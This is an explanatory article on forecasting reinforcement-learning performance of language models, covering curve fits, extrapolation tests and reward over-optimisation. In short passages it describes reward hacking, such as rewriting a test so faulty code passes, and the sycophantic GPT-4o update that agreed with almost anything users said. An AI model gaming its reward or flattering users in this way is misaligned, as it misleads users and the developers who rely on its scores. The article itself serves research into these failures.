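# Reward over-optimisation and the limits of forecasting reinforcement learning performance at larger training budgets

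## What an RL forecast predicts, and the three ways it can fail

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-graded answers more likely. This stage of training comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. An RL forecast uses a run's early scores to estimate the score the model would reach if the run went on for longer. Reward over-optimisation is one reason even an accurate forecast can mislead, because past some point more training may raise the score while making the answers worse.

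Developers can already forecast pretraining loss well, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good guide to a model's strength at the end of pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the RL stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a model with heavy RL training, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The evaluation set-ups differed, so a gap of three points may mean little. Still, nobody could have predicted these rankings from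 the loss, so RL needs its own forecast.

### How RL changes the model

The *policy* is the model being trained. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The *starting policy* is the model before RL begins.

In each training step, the policy receives a batch of prompts and writes several responses to each one. The scorer gives each response a numerical reward. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of all the responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy tries a maths problem 16 times and succeeds four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Many recipes also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. The update then makes the words in the right answers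 more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, with a stronger push when the advantage is further from zero. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) start from a scheme of this kind in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their usual batch has 48 maths prompts with 16 responses each, or 768 responses per step.

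### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. Its prediction becomes the reward. Some developers replace the people with an AI judge. For maths and code, a program can often check the response automatically by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. For tasks with no single right answer, a grading model can mark the response against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, but the marks still depend on that model's judgement.

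Each scorer has its own weak points. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) argues that a reward model reduces many context-dependent human values to one number, so a confident tone or neat formatting can earn reward on its own. An AI judge passes its blind spots on to the model it helps train. Even an automatic check, which seems more reliable, gives a lucky guess with made-up reasoning the same reward as a valid derivation if it checks only the final answer.

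The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, whatever its source. It stands in for the *true reward*, the quality the developer wants, which usually nobody can measure on every response. Goodhart's law describes the risk: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Reward hacking* is earning reward in a way the developer did not intend, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes.

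To study the gap between proxy and true reward, researchers need a substitute for the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a cheap replacement for human judges and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained a policy against one of the smaller models. The large model's score is the *gold reward*, and the smaller model's score is the proxy reward. In their runs, the gold reward first rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward is itself a proxy for what people want, as Lambert also notes in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, so real reward models may go wrong in somewhat different ways.

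### Measuring how far the policy has moved

A reward model learns from a collection of responses, often ones close to what the starting policy would write. As training changes the policy, its responses look less and less like those, and the reward model has to score kinds of text it has rarely or never seen. Researchers therefore track how far the policy has moved, usually by measuring its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting policy. This is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

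Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The starting policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, A has 0.9 and B has 0.1. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms. If the two policies were identical, the divergence would be zero. Now suppose that A was rare at the start, with a probability of 0.01, and that training again takes it to 0.9:

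KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99) = 4.050 − 0.229 = 3.821 nats.

The final policy is the same, but the divergence is ten times as large because the starting policy almost never wrote A. Many formulas use the square root of the KL divergence, written *d*, which is 0.61 in the first case and 1.95 in the second. There are far too many possible real responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples.

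In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from drifting. Khatri and colleagues leave this penalty out, as several other large reasoning projects have done. Gao and colleagues found that, without the penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. They also warn against inferring too much from the size of the KL divergence, because a policy can move a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

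### Why developers want forecasts

Developers measure the size of a run in steps (updates to the policy) or in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). The two are not interchangeable, since a step with longer responses takes more GPU-hours. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, or about 13.5 GPU-hours per step. GPU-hours on different chips are not directly comparable either. Even a count of arithmetic operations doesn't show how the computation was divided. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) splits the total into writing responses, updating the policy and computing rewards. Two runs with the same total can divide it very differently, and a larger policy gets fewer responses or updates out of the same budget.

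The compute used for RL has grown fast. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues reported that it rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. RL could still be a small share of training at that time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a later and more extreme case. The company, which makes a code editor, scaled RL 20 times further than for its previous model, on the same pretrained base, and used more compute after pretraining, including work other than RL, than during it. This is one company's account of one product.

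The evidence for 2026 is better on gains than on compute. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further RL on Kimi K3, an open 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already undergone extensive RL for coding. The extra training still added five or six points on many benchmarks, and raised the score on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a coding test, from 44.2% to 50.0%. Anyone who assumed that K3's first round of RL had used up the available gains would have forecast too low.

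The multiples between generations are a weak basis for a forecast. The research institute Epoch AI describes the data on RL scaling as thin and thinks RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, so the same amount of compute should now produce a larger improvement.

Some experimental evidence supports spending a larger share on RL as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of dividing fixed budgets between pretraining and RL to find the best split. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased. The model is tiny by current standards, so the direction of the result is more useful than the percentages.

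Much of the cost of developing a model lies outside its final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A dependable forecast would let a developer spend less on experiments by stopping poor candidates early. Such forecasts matter even more to groups with little compute. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of their reach.

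Developers choose recipes (the full set of training choices, from the loss function to the batch size) on small runs and hope that the choice holds on large ones. Khatri and colleagues made their first comparisons at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and their second round at 16,000, about a sixth of the compute used in their longest run. They found that a method which leads on a small budget can fall behind on a large one, so developers need to know where each recipe's curve is heading as well as its early scores. The literature on that question is still small, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) counts only a few earlier works. Wilhelm proposes a grid of small pilot runs before any expensive one, as a diagnostic rather than a guarantee.

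### Three runs with the same beginning

An RL forecast predicts one particular score. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 problems from their training collection and had the policy attempt each one 16 times every 100 steps. They fitted a curve to the average pass rate and extended it to larger amounts of compute. The forecast therefore applies to one model, one set of training data and one recipe, and it covers new problems similar to the training problems. Scores on other tests can follow a different trend. In the same study, runs with small batches stopped improving early on separate benchmarks while the pass rate on the 1,000 problems was still rising.

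Suppose a developer has trained a model for 4,000 GPU-hours and forecasts a score of 0.52 at 8,000 and 0.58 at 16,000. The tables below use invented numbers to show three ways the run might continue. "True quality" is the share of responses that a panel of experts would approve. The developer does not measure it during the run.

In the first run the score flattens too early:

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
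|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | | | | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| True quality | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

This is *saturation*. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so every such curve flattens eventually, and a good forecast allows for that. Here the curve flattened sooner than expected. The developer has wasted some compute, but the extra training has not made the model worse.

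In the second run training becomes unstable:

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | | | | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Score | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| True quality | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Responses may grow longer until training breaks down. Small numerical differences can also destabilise training, because the software that generates the responses and the software that updates the policy compute slightly different probabilities for the same words. Khatri and colleagues kept their first comparisons short because some recipes became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. The developer can at least see such a collapse and return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

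In the third run the forecast comes true:

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | | | | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| True quality | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The model at 16,000 GPU-hours is much worse than the one at 4,000, although its score is exactly what the developer hoped for. This is *over-optimisation*, which differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it scores lower on new ones. As Lambert explains, an over-optimised model does get better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old. Testing on held-out prompts won't reveal the problem if the same scorer grades them.

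Up to 4,000 GPU-hours, the three runs' scores differ by no more than 0.01, so no curve-fitting method could tell the runs apart from those scores. Asking the experts at that point would not have helped either, because true quality was rising equally in all three.

A case similar to the third occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later because the model agreed with almost anything users told it. According to Lambert, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and under RL this reward overpowered the main ones. The new reward may have made the model worse from the first step, so this is not a clean example of quality rising and then falling. But the usual measurements gave no warning, since offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert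 testers said the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion.

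## Fitting a curve to the early part of a run

The forecasts of 0.52 and 0.58 in the invented runs above would come from fitting a curve. A developer picks a formula with a few adjustable numbers, finds the values that bring it closest to the scores so far, and uses the result to predict the score at a larger budget. The choice of formula matters because formulas that agree closely early in a run can differ by 30 percentage points later.

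Pretraining scaling laws are only a loose precedent for fitting RL curves. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes pretraining laws as highly standardised and RL laws as "much messier and bespoke". A pretraining law usually predicts loss from the results of many separately trained models, while an RL curve often predicts pass rate from one model's results over a single run.

### Taking the measurements

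Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000. They needed separate problems for evaluation because their runs went through the training set several times. Each evaluation used 16 attempts per problem, or 16,000 responses in total, so the sampling error of the average is at most about 0.004.

They then leave out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is roughly one pass through the training problems, or 1,000 steps. The score climbs quickly and almost in a straight line during this period, then follows a different pattern. The cutoff is a rule of thumb. A later one left too few points to fit, and an earlier one often let in noise. The choice hardly mattered in their stable runs. Fits to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run gave the same ceiling whether they started at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours. The cutoff helps more with less stable recipes,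 which often level off early or stray from the curve for a while.

### The S-shaped curve

The formula they fit to the remaining points is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far and R(C) is the pass rate on the held-out problems. R₀ is the pass rate before RL, which the developer can measure. A is the *asymptote*, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, so a smaller value means faster progress. The curve is a stretched S, or *sigmoid*, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

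B sets how steep the S-curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 9 times as much compute if B is 2, and 81 times as much if B is 1. For their standard recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues found A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. By the formula, going from 10% to 90% would then take about 10 times as much compute. When they trained on maths and code together, the curve for code had a B of 1.09, which implies about 56 times as much.

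Fitting A, B and C_mid together was difficult, so they used a grid search. They tried 71 values of A between 0.45 and 0.80, each with 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. For each of these 7,100 pairs they found the best B, then kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared differences between the curve and the measurements. This search cannot return a ceiling A above 0.80. That limit did not affect their large runs, where the fitted ceilings were between 0.585 and 0.710, but anyone who uses the method on a stronger model will need a wider grid.

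The team ran the same recipe three times to see how much the result varies by chance. The fitted ceiling, A, varied by at most 0.015, and the team treats differences of less than 0.02 as noise. B is harder to compare because its error depends on A. If two recipes have ceilings within 0.02 of each other, the team refits both curves with the average A before comparing their values of B.

### Why they turned down a power law

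In a power law, one quantity changes in proportion to another raised to a fixed power. The usual version for a score that levels off is

R(C) = A − D / C^B

The power law also has a ceiling, and when C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid is almost the same as a power law with D = (A − R₀) × C_mid^B. At low compute the two differ because the power law falls without limit. With R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 2 and C_mid = 3,000 GPU-hours, the two formulas differ by about 0.001 at 12,000 GPU-hours, but at 1,500 the power law gives a pass rate of −0.63.

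A developer who uses a power law therefore has to discard more of the early run, and RL runs produce few data points. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues provided only about 75 evaluations, and its score levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, and one fitted between 5,000 and 50,000 gave 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the late part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, when a forecast is much less useful.

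This is good evidence for the sigmoid over the power law, but it comes from one run, and the data used for the fit already covered most of the bend in the curve. With the fitted values for that run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909), the model had made about 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours.

### Two laws without a fitted ceiling

Many runs stop well before the score levels off. For these, some researchers use a *log-linear* law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b, to the score:

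R(C) = R_ref + b × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R_ref is the score at some chosen reference compute, C_ref. This formula has no ceiling, so a rising line must eventually pass 1, the highest possible pass rate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a prominent case from Meta, which reported in an April 2026 post on its model Muse Spark that training scores grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps.

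*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses the same law for small models that learn to solve chess puzzles. Most of its runs covered only the early part of the curve, and the asymptote was "weakly identified", meaning that very different values of A fitted about equally well. Only the runs with the 20-million-parameter model had enough data to determine the sigmoid. The paper derives the line from the sigmoid as its tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at one point. The slope of that tangent is

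b = B × ln 10 × (R − R₀) × (A − R) / (A − R₀)

The slope is small when the score R is near R₀ or A and largest halfway between the two. With the values used above, the slope is 0.107 per doubling of compute at 3,000 GPU-hours and 0.024 at 12,000. A fitted slope therefore depends on which part of the run the developer measured. The fitted slopes were low on the easiest chess puzzles because the larger models were already close to their maximum.

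Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fit a power law to the error rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

log L = −k × log C + E

Under this formula, each doubling of compute removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. Cheng and colleagues group it with the log-linear laws, but the straight line is in the logarithm of the error rate, not in the score. This matters for long forecasts because the formula never predicts a pass rate above 1. However, it has no term for errors that training cannot remove, so it implies that every model would approach 1 given enough compute. A few wrong reference answers in the test set would break that assumption.

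The law fitted well across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and also across a set of Llama 3 models. Tan and colleagues do report a kind of saturation, but it concerns the learning rate k, which grows more slowly as models get larger:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

N is the number of parameters, and K_max and N₀ are fitted constants. The formula limits how much faster a bigger model learns, but not the score it can reach. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at about 59% on the held-out problems, so the data provide little evidence about what would happen near 100%.

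### The same early scores, three forecasts

Suppose a run follows a sigmoid with R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 2 and C_mid = 3,000 GPU-hours, which is close to the standard recipe above. The developer has scores up to 6,000 GPU-hours. The table compares the true curve with a log-linear law and a power law in the error rate, both drawn through the scores at 1,500 and 6,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 100,000 |
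|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (ceiling 0.61) | 0.362 | 0.455 | 0.548 | 0.592 | 0.610 |
| Power law in the error rate (ceiling 1) | 0.362 | 0.463 | 0.548 | 0.620 | 0.775 |
| Log-linear law (no ceiling) | 0.362 | 0.455 | 0.548 | 0.641 | 0.925 |

Up to 6,000 GPU-hours, the log-linear law stays within about 0.005 of the true curve, which is little more than the sampling error of a single evaluation. At 12,000 GPU-hours it is too high by 0.049. At 100,000 it predicts 0.93 for a model that will score 0.61, and at about 174,000 its prediction exceeds 1. The power law in the error rate differs from the true curve by up to 0.012 inside the window and eventually lies between the other two curves.

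A developer with about 30 evaluations between 1,500 and 6,000 GPU-hours might notice that the scores bend slightly away from the line. But scores in a real run also fluctuate for reasons other than sampling, and these fluctuations can easily hide a bend of 0.005.

Choosing the sigmoid does not solve the problem if the measurements stop sooner. Suppose the same run ends at 3,000 GPU-hours, where the S is steepest. A second sigmoid, with A = 0.80, B = 1.67 and C_mid = 4,850, passes through the same scores at 1,500 and 3,000 GPU-hours and stays within 0.003 of the first in between. Its forecast for 100,000 GPU-hours is 0.80. Before the bend, a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives almost the same scores as a lower ceiling with an earlier one, so data that end there cannot determine the ceiling, A.

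Some of the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues report were fitted to windows not much longer than this. Their baseline recipe became unstable beyond about 3,500 GPU-hours, which leaves about 2,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 13 evaluations, once the early part of the run is cut off. Their error margin of 0.02 comes from repeated runs of a stable recipe trained for much longer, so it probably understates the uncertainty in comparisons that use these short windows.

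Cheng and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, once on maths alone and once on maths with some code, and fitted both the sigmoid and the log-linear law to its scores on five benchmarks. They judged the fits by R², the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for. For the maths-only run on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, R² was 0.981 for the sigmoid and 0.982 for the log-linear law, too close to choose between them on that basis.

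On MATH500, another maths test, the sigmoid had an R² of 0.982, but the fitted A was 1.000, the upper limit of the search. C_mid was 4,170 GPU-hours, near the end of the window. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, A was again 1.000 and C_mid was more than a million GPU-hours, far more than the team had used in any run. These values describe the shape of the early scores but can't be used to estimate a ceiling.

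The fitted ceiling can depend on the unit used to measure compute. For the run with maths and code, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in training steps. Both fits used the same scores. Repeating a fit with the other unit is easy, and a shift of 0.1 in the ceiling is a clear warning not to rely on it.

### Why both formulas fit

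Researchers first used the sigmoid because it was a convenient shape for a score with a floor and a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why both it and the log-linear law work. In their model, the policy answers a problem by first picking a strategy and then carrying it out. RL makes the policy more likely to pick one of the problem's valid strategies.

Call the probability of picking a valid strategy v. If the updates are small and the KL penalty is close to zero, v changes at a rate proportional to

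[v × (1 − v)]²

Progress is slow when valid strategies are rare, because the policy has few successes to learn from. It is fastest when v is one half, and slows again when nearly every attempt uses a valid strategy and there are few failures left to contrast with the successes. This gives the slow start, rapid middle and levelling off of an S. The exact solution, however, is neither of the two formulas. The compute needed to raise v from its initial value v₀ is proportional to H(v) − H(v₀), where

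H(v) = (2v − 1) / (v × (1 − v)) + 2 × ln(v / (1 − v))

Deriving the two laws from here requires several strong assumptions. The policy trains on a single prompt and can in principle learn the right answer. After some point, it no longer gets better at carrying out strategies, and only its choice of strategy changes. At that point, all valid strategies are equally likely, and so are all invalid ones. Training raises scores on the benchmark problems only by changing which strategies the policy picks there. Finally, the time since that point serves as a proxy for compute.

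A real run has thousands of prompts, and the policy may be improving at both stages at once. The developer also cannot see when the second phase begins, and the fits to real runs count compute from the start of RL. The theory is best read as explaining how such curves could arise.

Under these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues prove that some sigmoid and some log-linear law each match the benchmark score to within an error of order (b − a)² throughout the stretch of training in which v rises from a to b. When the stretch is short, halving it cuts the bound on the error to about a quarter. This scaling alone is unremarkable, because a straight line does equally well on a short enough piece of any smooth curve. The more useful part of the result is a numerical bound on the error for a particular window.

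The main text gives error bounds below 1% for windows up to 0.30 wide, but the appendix includes a case with v rising from 0.65 to 0.95 where the bound is 4.90% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the log-linear law. The benchmark score rises by only about five percentage points over that window, so the sigmoid's bound is almost as large as the entire gain, although the real error may be smaller.

Beyond the window, the fitted line's error has no bound. Suppose v is 0.1 when the second phase begins, and a developer fits a log-linear law through the points where v is 0.3 and 0.6. In the model, the second point takes 54% more compute than the first, and between them the line is never off by more than 0.03. By the time compute reaches about four times its level at the start of the window, v is 0.95 but the line predicts 1.25.

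A sigmoid through the same two points predicts 0.96, which is very close, but only if the developer already knows that the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1. The theorem guarantees that a suitable sigmoid exists for the window, but the paper warns that the fitted A may differ from the score the run finally reaches. The log-linear law and the sigmoid both fitted the early scores of the team's two Qwen runs well. When the team trained both models for longer, the maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the run with added code bent towards the sigmoid.

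## How far past the fitted range forecasts have held

Only the later scores showed which formula suited each of the two runs by Cheng and colleagues, and any forecast needs the same check. The developer fits a curve to the scores from an early stretch of compute (the *fitting window*), lets the run continue, and compares the new scores with the curve. The *extrapolation factor* is the compute at the test point divided by the compute at the end of the window. A curve fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours and tested at 100,000 has a factor of 2.

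In the language model tests described below, forecasts extend past the fitted range by factors of roughly 2 to 3.4. A study of game-playing agents reached a factor of 100, but it measured performance differently and used many more training runs. The factor alone doesn't show how hard a test was. If the score barely changes between the end of the fitted range and the test point, guessing "no change" will work about as well as fitting a curve.

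### Doubling the length of a maths run

Khatri and colleagues ran three main tests, all scored on their held-out maths problems. In the first, they fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, with the 8-billion-parameter model, and extrapolated it to 100,000. In the second, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with Llama 4 Scout and extrapolated it to 45,000, which is 2.8 times the fitted range. Scout is a larger, mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. In the third, they trained variants of their recipe, each with one ingredient changed back to an older choice, then fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated them to 16,000.

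In all three tests, the later scores lay close to the extended curve. The team shows this on plots but does not quantify the forecast error, though its refits of the longest run roughly indicate how large it was. Adding the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours raised the ceiling from 0.645 to 0.655, within the team's error margin of 0.02, and lowered B from 1.70 to 1.56.

The fitted values also show how much there was left to predict:

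| Run | End of window (GPU-hours) | Share of eventual gain by then | Test point (GPU-hours) | Share forecast by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, longest run | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |
| 8B model, standard recipe | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |

In every case the fitting window ended well after the bend. For the longest run, the curve implied that the second 50,000 GPU-hours would add about 5% of the total gain, which is at most 0.03 in pass rate, or about 0.016 if the model started at 0.30. Predicting no change would have been off by about the error margin. These tests are good evidence that the runs neither collapsed nor climbed past their ceilings, but much weaker evidence that a fit can find the ceiling before the score begins to bend.

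Khatri and colleagues ran what was probably a harder test by raising the limit on response length from about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 32,000, which slowed early progress. The fitted curve's midpoint moved from 2,542 GPU-hours to 11,272, and its ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645. They fitted the curve to the first half of the planned budget, and the rest of the run followed the forecast with the higher ceiling. When they trained on maths and code together and fitted a separate curve for each subject, later results also followed both curves.

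### Recipes that left their curves

Khatri and colleagues compared their own recipe with several published ones. They singled out theirs and the one from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, as stable recipes that stayed close to their fitted curves. The recipe based on DeepSeek's work, which uses an algorithm called GRPO, became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours.

At the usual batch size, training typically broke down once 10–15% of responses were cut off by the length limit, and the score did not recover without intervention. In the team's own recipe, the share of cut-off responses stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training, and with Scout it stayed below 2%.

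Another loss function, GSPO, failed more abruptly, with several runs losing performance partway through. The 8-billion-parameter model recovered when restarted from an earlier checkpoint, but Scout broke down again after repeated restarts. The team looked for a bug and found none.

The S-curve never falls, so it can't represent any of this. Its forecast holds only if training stays stable, and developers often learn whether a recipe is stable by running it. The team's baseline lasted about 3,500 GPU-hours and versions with a single improvement lasted 5,000 to 7,000, while the combined recipe, with a larger batch, reached 100,000. Knowing that stable recipes are predictable is therefore of limited help to someone with a new recipe and a short pilot run. A rising share of unfinished responses does give some warning of at least one kind of failure.

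### Benchmarks unlike the training problems

The tests so far used new problems from the same source as the training problems (*in-distribution*). Developers usually also care about performance on tasks that differ from the training set (*out-of-distribution*).

Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of each Qwen run, then continued the run to step 350. The full run had 1.75 times as many steps but used nearly twice the compute, because the responses grew longer. The team measured performance on three maths benchmarks, the coding test LiveCodeBench and the planning test ACPBench.

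The log-linear law suited the run trained on 48,000 maths problems alone. When 5,000 coding problems were added to the same set, the S-curve did better on MATH500, the AIME competition problems, ACPBench and the average of all five benchmarks, and the log-linear forecast was increasingly too high. The team could not tell from the early fits that adding code would change which formula worked.

On AIME 2024, the log-linear law fitted to the maths-only run predicts a gain of 3.9 percentage points when compute doubles. The S-curve predicts about 1.5 points between 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours, which is roughly the range tested. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and with 32 attempts at each, sampling error alone can reach 1.6 points, so a single evaluation could hardly separate the two forecasts. For the run with code, the corresponding gains are 6.6 and 1.6 points, a difference that is much easier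 to detect.

Scores on the maths benchmarks stayed near their forecasts, while coding and planning scores were more erratic. This difference was already visible in the early fits. In the maths-only run, the S-curve accounted for 98% of the variation in AIME 2024 scores inside the fitting window, but only 88% for LiveCodeBench and 86% for ACPBench. The five-benchmark average was smoother than some of the individual scores, so a good forecast of the average does not guarantee a good forecast for any one skill.

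It is hard to predict even whether training on one subject will raise or lower scores on others. By step 200, maths training had raised Qwen's ACPBench score from 54.3% to 66.1% and lowered its score on ToolUse, a test of calling software tools correctly, from 30.9% to 22.7%. When Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same maths problems, its ACPBench score fell from 69.3% to 65.0% and its ToolUse score rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Models that Tan and colleagues trained on maths alone improved on other maths tests but changed little on code and science questions, and some of the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. A developer who wants to forecast coding performance therefore has to measure it during the run.

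### From small models to large ones

Tan and colleagues made two kinds of forecast. The first, like the tests above, predicted the rest of a run from its early steps. In their clearest example, they fitted an S-shaped alternative to their main formula to the first 30 steps (29%) of runs with models of 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the curve closely matched the remaining scores. The full runs were 3.4 times as long as the fitted part, the largest ratio among these language-model tests, but they lasted only about 100 steps, compared with 7,400 in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues.

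The second kind of forecast used smaller models to predict how a larger one would learn. The learning rate k sets how quickly errors shrink as compute grows. The team fitted its formula for k to models of up to 32 billion parameters, then applied it to the 72-billion-parameter model. With the published constants, the formula predicts k = 0.122 for the base model. A fit that included the early steps of the 72-billion-parameter model gives 0.114, so the forecast was about 7% too high. For the instruction-tuned version, both fits give 0.103.

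An error of 7% in k matters little, because after a tenfold increase in compute, 75% of the errors remain with one value and 77% with the other. A larger problem is that the team has no formula for E, the constant that sets the height of the line. The developer can use the small models to estimate how fast the large one will improve, but still has to run the large one for a while to find out where it starts.

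Pretraining loss offers another way to forecast RL performance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* applied the same RL recipe to chess models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with different amounts of pretraining. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after RL. The rank correlation between loss and puzzles solved had a magnitude of 0.93 after 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations of RL and 0.99 after 10²⁰. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. The pattern appeared again in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths, with RL started from 14 points in its pretraining.

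This doesn't conflict with the finding that the Claude models had nearly equal pretraining loss but different capabilities. The chess models all received the same kind of RL, but commercial models also differ in their RL. Pretraining loss may indicate which model will be more capable after RL when the RL is the same, but not when it differs.

The researchers checked their combined law by leaving out one run at a time, fitting the law to the others and predicting the missing run. The predictions were good when the researchers supplied the run's actual pretraining loss. However, the missing run is usually close in size and compute to some of the others, so the check mostly tests interpolation. The paper also plots the best split of compute for models of up to 2 billion parameters, but the points beyond the trained sizes are simulated with the fitted law.

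### Game-playing agents and the choice of measure

Research on games has a longer history of such forecasts. Researchers usually score an agent by its *mean episode return*, the average total reward per game, which can jump when the agent discovers a new source of reward. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* recounts that Hilton, Tang and Schulman proposed *intrinsic performance* in 2023 to get around this problem. It is the smallest amount of training compute that would produce an equally good agent. This measure grows smoothly by design and helps researchers decide how large a model to train. It can't forecast how good the best agent will be at a given compute budget, because for that agent the measure equals the budget. Tan and colleagues looked for a similar measure for large language models but did not find one.

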